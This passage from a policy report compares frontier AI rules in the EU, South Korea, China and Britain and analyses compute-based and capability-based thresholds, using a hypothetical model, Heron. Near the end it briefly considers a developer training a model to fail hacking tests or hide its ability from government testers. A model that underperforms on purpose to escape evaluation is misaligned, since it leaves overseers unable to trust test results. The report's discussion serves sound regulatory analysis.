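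The Commission's evaluation power is also new. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission has held its evaluation power for four months, which is too short a time to show how willing it will be to use it against a large American company.

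### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the European rules but has much smaller penalties. Article 32 requires the developer of a system above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A foreign company with enough revenue or Korean users must also appoint a representative in the country. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order companies to correct them.

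The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised before the law took effect to hold off on fines for at least a year. A company of Tarn's size would find that sum trivial and would probably worry more about a correction order or damage to its reputation.

China comes closest to requiring government clearance, though mostly for reasons other than how capable a model is. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company offering a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies do both before opening a chatbot to the public, and officials can question the model themselves before accepting the filing.

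China's national standard for these assessments deals largely with the text and images a model produces and the data its developer used. Companies check under the standard for content that, for instance, threatens state power, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. A model could give acceptable answers to all the test questions and still be very good at hacking into a bank's computers. China's filing system shows that a government can examine models before release on a large scale, but it offers little guidance on how to test for hacking ability.

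The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run from abroad. If Tarn offered Heron there without complying, the regulator could have the service blocked. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public, so they would not apply to Tarn if it did not offer Heron there.

| Place | What Tarn would owe for Heron in early December 2026 | Could officials test Heron themselves? |
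|---|---|---|
| California | A public safety framework, a report at release, and incident reports | SB 53 gives them no such power |
| European Union | Its own evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and a local representative | Yes, since August 2026, under Article 92 |
| South Korea | A risk assessment for the ministry and, above certain thresholds, a local representative | The ministry can investigate suspected breaches |
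| China | A security assessment and filing before public launch | Yes, mainly for content |
| Britain | No duty specific to frontier models | Only if Tarn agrees |

### Britain's missing powers

Britain's AISI tests unreleased models, but no law requires companies to hand them over. California has a statute but no testing team.

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, argued that this arrangement was no longer enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, four of which directly concern testing.

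The British government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model. If Tarn decides it is too busy to let AISI test Heron before launch, the institute cannot compel it to. Britain also does not require independent verification of a developer's safety claims. If Tarn announced that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to misuse Heron for hacking, no outsider would have a right to check.

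A developer also does not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. A power of access would not solve this, because AISI would still have to find any danger itself, in whatever time it had. A duty to produce evidence would make Tarn show why Heron was safe enough, and officials could concentrate on the weak points in its case.

British ministers cannot restrict or halt the release of a dangerous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs think a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

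The other six gaps include weak controls on models that developers use internally before release, and the lack of agreed definitions of unacceptable harm, which would make a power to stop releases hard to use fairly. The committee also wants compulsory incident reporting, stronger safeguards for models that anyone can download, better routes to compensation and more protection for whistleblowers.

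Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar view two months earlier, in a report concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them, and that the law does not target the companies that build the systems. Large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses are often less able to spot the risks.

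### A testing power in the cyber bill

The government was open to some legislation in the autumn. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, he announced in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that ministers were looking at ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was already going through the House of Lords and mainly concerns the security of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water.

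On 19 October the British government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refuse.

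The bill would apply to a foreign developer through its customers. If a British energy company used Heron to help run its network, Tarn could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill. Smith opposes the clause and so has reason to stress how far it might reach. But a power to examine important suppliers is not unusual in cybersecurity law, and both accounts can be right if the clause is broad and ministers intend to use it narrowly.

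Even on Smith's reading, the bill would not give Britain a general testing mandate. Ministers could act against a model that an essential service relied on, but perhaps not against one that only hackers found useful. The bill had not passed by early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

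### Would acting alone cost Britain access?

Speaking for the government in a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring frontier models to be independently tested before release. He worried that if Britain legislated, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He argued that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

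But a day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had argued that independent evaluation before release should become an established requirement for AI models, including those that anyone can download, as it is for aircraft and medicines. She left open whether Britain should legislate alone. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about £1 to £25,000.

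Reynolds is right that Britain has a lot to lose. A University of Surrey press release on AI and hacking describes the country as strong in AI research but doing little frontier development of its own. Government departments already use foreign models to defend themselves. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to Narayan. If American developers kept their best models out of Britain, British defenders would have weaker tools, while attackers abroad might still have access to the best ones.

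Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is harder to accept as it stands. South Korea has passed a law that binds foreign developers, and so has the EU, a much larger market. But neither law makes independent government testing a condition of release, which is the requirement Reynolds was discussing. Their experience therefore shows that foreign companies will accept some duties, but not how they would react to compulsory testing.

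The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models away comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Its researchers looked at 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared when they reached different markets. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith cites these figures as a sign that regulatory friction is already slowing British access.

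The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially as it applies to training models on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a broad index of capability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could build on the model from the start.

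This weakens Reynolds's argument but does not refute it. The AI Act's duties applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Companies may behave differently once they face fines. Data protection law also offers Reynolds some support, because companies have sometimes kept products out of a market when they were unsure what the rules allowed. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate of delay to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. A vague British testing law might well cause similar delays.

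A clear British law with a short deadline need not delay a launch, much like a compulsory 30-day test in the United States, so Reynolds's argument is fairly weak against such a law. It is much stronger against an approval rule with no deadline, which might well make Tarn launch elsewhere first. Byrne replies, correctly, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer that objected to the terms would give up less by leaving.

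Officials worry about losing the models themselves and, separately, about AISI losing early access to them. According to Constantin, they fear that a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American systems. The fear is reasonable. Tarn's engineers can now talk openly with AISI because nothing they reveal will lead to a penalty. If the same conversation could lead to a ban, Tarn's lawyers would want to control what the engineers said. Parliament could reduce the problem by keeping AISI as a technical body and giving enforcement to someone else, though companies would still know that the two were likely to talk.

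But British access was not secure without a law either. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. It succeeded, and the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The need for such an effort suggests that access had been at risk, which supports the committee's point that an arrangement based on goodwill can end if that goodwill is lost.

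The US government may now have more influence than the British government over British access to highly capable models. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos that it offered to selected organisations. GovAI also suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. If Reynolds holds back from legislation, that will not protect Britain from an American decision to restrict access, but a law that annoyed the White House could make such a decision more likely.

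His argument barely applies to models that anyone can download. The MPs are particularly concerned about these because Chinese developers are releasing increasingly capable ones, and nobody can withdraw them after release. People in Britain could still download them whatever Parliament did, so a testing duty would not cut off access. But a Chinese developer with no British office could ignore the duty, so the law would achieve little for these models.

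The British government would rather reach an agreement with other countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If every major market required similar tests, a developer could not escape them by avoiding Britain. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of the technology. An agreement strong enough to replace domestic law may be years away.

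Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish, and the committee also wants an international convention, so the two sides are closer than they sounded in the December interview. They disagree mainly about what Britain should do while it waits. A modest law could give AISI a legal right to the access it already has, with a fixed testing period and no power to block releases. This would still risk some goodwill, but it would ask cooperative developers for little more than they already give, so they seem unlikely to abandon the British market over it.

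## Thresholds based on training compute and company size

Lawmakers turn first to training compute and company size mainly because a developer knows both before it has a model to test. Bommasani and colleagues point out that when a developer learns it is covered also limits what a law can require. If a threshold depended on the number of users, Tarn might learn only after launch that a rule on training data applied to Heron, too late to comply.

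Developers also have fairly well-established methods for counting operations, and the companies that run data centres may be able to confirm a developer's figure, but officials would need a way to see the relevant records. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires the Energy Department to propose continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, but only in its later plan for permanent oversight.

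### Estimating the total

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each a short word or part of a longer one. For every token, each active parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six. N includes only active parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the idle ones add almost no operations.

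Take a model with 10^12 active parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

This model's training compute is just above a threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same data, would use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but is only 12% of 10^26.

A developer close to the threshold could stay below it fairly easily. Training the larger model on a fifth less data would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^25, so the 10^26 rules would not apply. The model would probably be only slightly weaker. Any fixed cut-off has this problem because risk rises gradually, while the legal duties start all at once.

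### The thresholds compared

Most of the laws and proposals use one of two compute figures, but they combine them with company size in quite different ways.

| Law or proposal | Training operations | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | No test |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
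| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | No test |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July: all frontier developers | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, July: large developers | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
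| FRONTIER Act, July: very large developers | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is the least rigid. Bommasani and colleagues point to Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission also consider a model's number of parameters, training data size, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can therefore apply the same rules to a model that used far fewer operations.

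Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold that combines the lower compute figure with a size test that excludes most companies. The FRONTIER Act starts from the higher figure and adds duties as a company grows. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks on release. The requirements for a safety plan, an audit and licensed assessors apply only at the two higher levels. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies are at the top level. A company's totals include its affiliates, so Tarn could not avoid the higher levels by splitting into subsidiaries.

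A rule can cover fewer companies if they must meet both financial tests rather than just one. Suppose a start-up called Wren has raised $3 billion from investors, spent $2 billion of it on AI research in the past year, and sold nothing. It then trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Wren's research spending alone would bring it under Anthropic's framework. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the fuller duties wouldn't apply.

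The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have been even more lenient toward Wren. It largely followed the state laws' definitions but added a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the draft because a company with plenty of capital and no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government, and says the FRONTIER Act fixes this.

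This only partly fixes the problem. Wren would have to publish its report and disclose serious incidents from the day it crossed the compute threshold. But the bill counts a company as a large developer only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so Wren would not need a safety plan or an auditor until its sales over three years passed $50 million. Anthropic's version, which requires meeting either threshold, is the better choice here because a company can do a lot of dangerous research before it sells anything.

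### How compute and ability come apart

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover the original model but not its equally capable successor, which would be far below the bill's threshold. The successor would still be above the EU's threshold, but an equally capable model developed five weeks later could fall below it. At the same rate, a rival could match Heron, which used 4 × 10^26 operations, with fewer than 10^26 after about 15 months.

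The true rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate implies a fall of nearly threefold a year. After two years, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range and less than 4 × 10^24 at the fast end. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from how well they break into computers. Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for an illustration, but a legislator could not safely write it into a statute as an automatic adjustment.

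A fixed threshold may still cover the newest and most capable models, as long as their developers keep using more computing. But models with abilities that were new a year or two earlier can fall below it. How much this matters depends on what defenders have done in the meantime. If hospitals have repaired the flaws that Heron could find, a cheap copy of Heron will do less harm than the original could have done.

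Distillation is a quicker way to get under a threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Suppose the teacher is Heron, with 10^12 active parameters, and it generates 2 × 10^12 tokens of training text. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so Heron uses roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. A student with 10^11 active parameters needs another 1.2 × 10^24 to learn from the text. The total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half of the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American ones.

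If the law also counted Heron's own training, the student would be far above every threshold in the table, but so would any small model that learned from Heron, including one that could only summarise emails. Bommasani and colleagues describe the accounting for distillation and synthetic data as complex, and the July FRONTIER text does not clearly settle it. The text counts the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This plainly covers a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose), but it is much less clear that it covers a company that only collects the model's answers.

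Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and the process strengthens whatever led to success. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the early focus on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, as an example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning has since become relatively more important. A law can partly solve this by counting the compute used in every stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would cross the threshold. But its developer would have to keep a running total, and a model could become a frontier model halfway through an improvement that nobody had planned when training began.

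Total training compute is a poor guide to danger, even when it includes every stage of training. Two companies might each use 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, one training its model on mathematics problems and the other on breaking into simulated networks. The totals would be identical, but the second model would probably be much better at hacking.

Training totals also leave out the compute used to run a model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt the same break-in a hundred times and keep the attempt that works. If a student model wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts would use about 2 × 10^17 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Those attempts might still turn a model that usually fails into a useful tool for an attacker. No threshold on training compute can capture this extra ability, because the customer decides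 after release how much compute to use.

Specialised models may need far less computing than general ones. Biden's 2023 order allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests one threshold for general ability and others for particular kinds of risk. The July FRONTIER text has no such provision, and its definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and a general range of uses. A model trained only to design proteins, or only to find flaws in industrial control software, could therefore fall outside the bill however much computing went into it.

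### Changing the thresholds

A legislature could reasonably pick an imperfect number if officials could correct it later. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update.

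Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, a limit that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any change would take at least 180 days to come into force.

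This conflicts with the aim of the thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives text. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because each year it takes fewer operations to train a model with a given dangerous ability. If the Under Secretary concluded in 2028 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could do what alarmed Congress about Mythos, the official could publish that conclusion but would have to ask Congress to act on it.

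One reason to allow increases is that, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will train ordinary models with over 10^26 operations, and a threshold that nobody could raise would eventually cover many models that pose no unusual danger. Allowing only increases also stops an agency from expanding its own authority without a vote. But the rule protects companies if the threshold becomes too strict without protecting the public if it becomes too loose. Congress could let officials lower the threshold within a stated range, perhaps no further than 10^25, and still keep control of larger changes.

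Setting the threshold in dollars instead of operations would not solve the problem. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million. That amount buys more computing each year, so a developer could train increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold.

### What a rough filter can and cannot do

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an inexpensive first filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that even a poor proxy can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies than a direct measure of ability. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a technically knowledgeable regulator can quickly exempt it.

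When training compute serves as a first filter, a closer look works well for models that the filter catches by mistake. It cannot help with a dangerous model that the filter misses, because nobody has a duty to examine that model. Defenders of compute as a first filter should therefore want a low threshold and quick exemptions. The EU and Anthropic both use a tenth of the figure in the American bills, which fits this purpose better. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is high and can only go up, so it is a weak filter for anything except the largest training runs.

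A low threshold would be hard to defend if every company above it had to pay for outside assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups that cannot manage even a basic audit might give up on launching products. Company-size tests are meant to prevent this. It would make little sense to demand the same paperwork from a ten-person company as from Google. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that his bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

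But small companies can also build important models. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were highly influential despite its size. They advise against general measures such as the number of employees, noting that even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount beside established companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI is a better measure and identifies the companies that can afford an audit, but it misses some companies whose models need one.

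The difficulty is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a small foreign company distils Heron into the student model described above and puts it online for free. At 5.2 × 10^24 operations, the student is below every general compute threshold in the table. The company has little revenue and has spent a few million dollars. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats an open-source release as deployment, so its rules can cover published models, but not one this small. The European Commission could designate the student as a systemic risk on other grounds, perhaps after a warning from its scientific panel, but by then people would have copies. A threshold based on user numbers would not help much either, because the developer of an open model often doesn't know how many people use it.

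Another question is whether the law should count the original training when someone modifies a downloaded model. Imagine that three people take an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and use another 10^21 to train it to attack bank networks. If the law counts only their own training, they are a hundred thousand times below the American threshold. If it also counts the original training, which is one way to read the FRONTIER Act, they become frontier developers and must submit a report to the government. A hobbyist who used the same amount of compute to train the model to write recipes would have to report too.

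Neither training compute nor company size can distinguish a model capable of attacking banks from a harmless one. A dangerous model distilled from a larger one can fall below a compute threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also bring in many harmless models, and better algorithms would soon put the next distilled model below the new threshold. Company-size thresholds widen the gap by exempting some companies that could release such a model.

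## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A threshold based on ability could separate a model that can attack banks from a harmless one of the same size. But testers cannot use "can attack banks" as a threshold until someone decides which banks, which attackers and how often an attack has to succeed.

### From a worry to a cut-off score

A regulator can turn a concern into a usable threshold in five steps: choose a harm, such as an attack on hospitals; describe an attacker and a route to that harm; identify the ability that route requires; design a test of that ability; and set a cut-off score with a safety margin.

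Officials first choose the harm they want to prevent, such as a cyberattack on a group of hospitals that causes 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from California's SB 53. Testing can't establish whether this is the right choice. An attack that exposed every patient's records but injured nobody could fall below both figures, and many patients would still call it a catastrophe.

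Next, the officials need to choose an attacker and a route of attack. The intelligence services of large states can already break into hospitals, so a model adds little to what they can do, while a lone teenager might fail even with excellent help. The officials settle on a criminal gang of three people with ordinary computing skills and $10,000. The gang buys a stolen staff password, uses that account to gain control of the whole network, and shuts the computers down. Officials can base this route on past attacks, but a new model may make possible a route that no gang has used, and the threshold won't cover it unless someone thinks of it.

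The third step is to work out which part of the route the gang cannot manage today. Stolen passwords are for sale, and anyone who controls a network can shut it down, but getting from one account to full control usually takes an expert. The officials therefore test whether a model can take control of a well-defended network from one ordinary account without expert help. If they have misjudged what holds gangs back, they will be testing for an ability that makes little difference to what gangs can do.

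The testers build ten simulated networks that resemble those of real hospitals, give the model an ordinary user account on each, and count how many it takes control of within 24 hours. They also have to decide whether the simulation includes security staff who notice the intrusion and respond, and how much computing power the model may use, either of which could change the score a lot.

The officials then need a cut-off, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Suppose they expect 20 gangs a year to get past a developer's account checks and attack one hospital group each. They also estimate that one takeover in 100 leads to a disaster of the size they chose, because hospitals usually recover in time. If the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the expected number of disasters a year is:

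20 × p × 0.01 = 0.2p

If the officials will accept at most one such disaster in ten years, or 0.1 a year, p can be at most 0.5, which sets the threshold at five takeovers out of ten. But the inputs are rough guesses, and changing them changes the threshold. If 40 gangs got through instead of 20, p could be at most 0.25.

A cut-off of five would leave no room for error, and luck has a large effect on a test of only ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and the networks equally hard, a model that truly succeeds half the time would score four or less in about 38% of tests. Lowering the cut-off to three would reduce the chance of missing that model to about 5%. The margin also helps if the testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, or if attackers later build better tools for it. But the lower cut-off also catches more models that are below the real line. A model that truly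 succeeds one time in five would reach it in about a third of tests.

Tarn's model Heron, with seven break-ins out of ten, is over the line with or without the margin.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies wrote capability thresholds into their safety plans before governments had any. The plans cover parts of the first three steps and leave most of the testing and scoring to the companies' own staff. Companies revise the plans often. The hacking thresholds below come from the versions that OpenAI published in April 2025, Anthropic in May and Google DeepMind in September.

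| Threshold | What the model can do | What result would show that a model had crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes existing obstacles to hacking on a large scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Repeated takeovers of realistic defended networks, or working exploits for software in use |
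| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Working exploits that the makers of many such systems confirm, or unaided attacks of a new kind on very well-defended test networks |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No test result on its own; someone must also estimate how many more attacks would follow and what damage they would do |
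| Anthropic | No formal threshold; the policy lists the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as one to investigate | None |

OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest to test because they mostly describe things a model does. If Heron finds unknown flaws in the software that runs hospital networks and writes working exploits for them, it probably meets the second half of "High". Tarn's lawyers could argue that the flaws don't matter in real operations, or that a network Heron took over was not "reasonably" well defended. Whether a model meets "Critical" depends on how many systems count as "many". This wording leaves room for argument about models near a threshold, but a very capable model would cross it on any sensible reading.

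Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people worry about, which makes it harder to test. Testers cannot work out from ten simulated networks how much harm to expect in the world. The company also needs estimates like the 20 gangs and the one takeover in 100, and an outsider without those estimates cannot check its conclusion. Under the February 2025 version, a model met the threshold if it could cut the cost or resources of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Testers could at least have approached that directly, by timing attackers with and without the model.

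Anthropic's policy did set formal thresholds for weapons. One covered significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That wording at least specifies the kind of attacker. For hacking, the policy mentioned restricted access and phased release as possible responses, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Outsiders could not have learned from the 2025 policy what test score would lead to that decision.

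Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI found the same weakness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety plans of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The plans often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

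The reviewers want each company to state the maximum risk it will tolerate, giving both a probability and a severity, as in the hospital example, where the limit is one disaster of a given size in ten years. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level or notice when it rises. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific in later versions of their plans, without a clear justification.

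The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria, which were based on a risk-management framework that one of the reviewers helped write. The team also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But anyone can check whether a plan defines "severe", so that finding does not depend much on the scoring.

The missing definitions matter more now that some laws refer to these plans. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If Tarn had promised to withhold any model that gave attackers "material uplift" and never defined the phrase, the state attorney general would find it hard to prove that releasing Heron broke the promise. A company with a precise threshold would be easier to fine, which gives companies a reason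 to keep their thresholds vague.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines "material uplift" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which develops such models itself. The definition assumes an attacker who has a little scientific training and aims to cause 100 or more casualties. For a biological weapon, that training means at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but no completed degree in the field. A model counts as giving material uplift if it improves the attacker's plans by a statistically significant and meaningful amount, compared with what the same kind of person can plan using public tools such as a search engine.

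Their results show how much a threshold's wording matters. When the team tested a model before release, experts sometimes rated its instructions as good as an expert's, and by one measure this happened for all four kinds of weapon. But the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A threshold based on "expert-level instructions" could therefore have applied to the model in all four areas, while one based on "material uplift" would have applied in only one. To use the same method for hacking, a company or government would have to choose the attacker, the harm and the baseline again.

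### A secret benchmark or a public scale

Under Trump's June order, officials build the benchmark and set its threshold in secret. The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, just after a sentence about both setting the threshold and designating models. The most natural reading is that the director decides both where the threshold is and which models have crossed it.

The NSA is well qualified to examine these models because it breaks into foreign networks itself. That work also gives it an interest in using such models, so it may judge Heron somewhat differently from an agency that only has to protect hospitals from it.

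Secrecy stops Tarn from training Heron to fail on the ten networks and so avoid the delay that a high score might bring. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for third-party audits, also recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming. Another reason for secrecy is that realistic tasks may contain flaws in software that hospitals still use, so publishing the tasks could help attackers.

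But a developer cannot plan for a standard it does not know. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* observes that the classified process gives the government flexibility but leaves it unclear how officials will set the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Tarn might learn how Heron scored, but it has no right to that information. If the NSA designated Heron but not a rival's equally capable model, Tarn could not tell whether the rival's model had scored lower or the rival had better political connections.

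In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public and durable framework. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), argues that American companies and their customers need to understand the rules, and that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

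The two sides want to protect different things, so a government could give each most of what it wants. It could publish the harm, the gang, the ability, the kind of test and the cut-off of three, and keep only the ten networks secret, replacing them from time to time. Schools do much the same when they publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions. Knowing the cut-off would give Tarn a reason to aim for a score of two, but hitting that score is hard without seeing the tasks. Tarn could still train Heron to do badly at hacking in general, and the testers would then have to find out whether the ability was gone or only hidden.

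*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal rules, calls for a public standard that defines hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the standard together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

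The proposal borrows from two American systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely according to how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, from basic precautions for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill to sealed laboratories for deadly microbes that have no treatment.

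A scale with several levels has an advantage over a single threshold because the duties can grow with the danger. A model that took over one of the ten networks might need only monitoring for misuse. At three networks, Tarn might have to check its customers' identities, and at seven it might have to limit Heron to vetted defenders. A small error in the score would then usually do less harm to a developer or the public than if a single threshold triggered all the duties at once.

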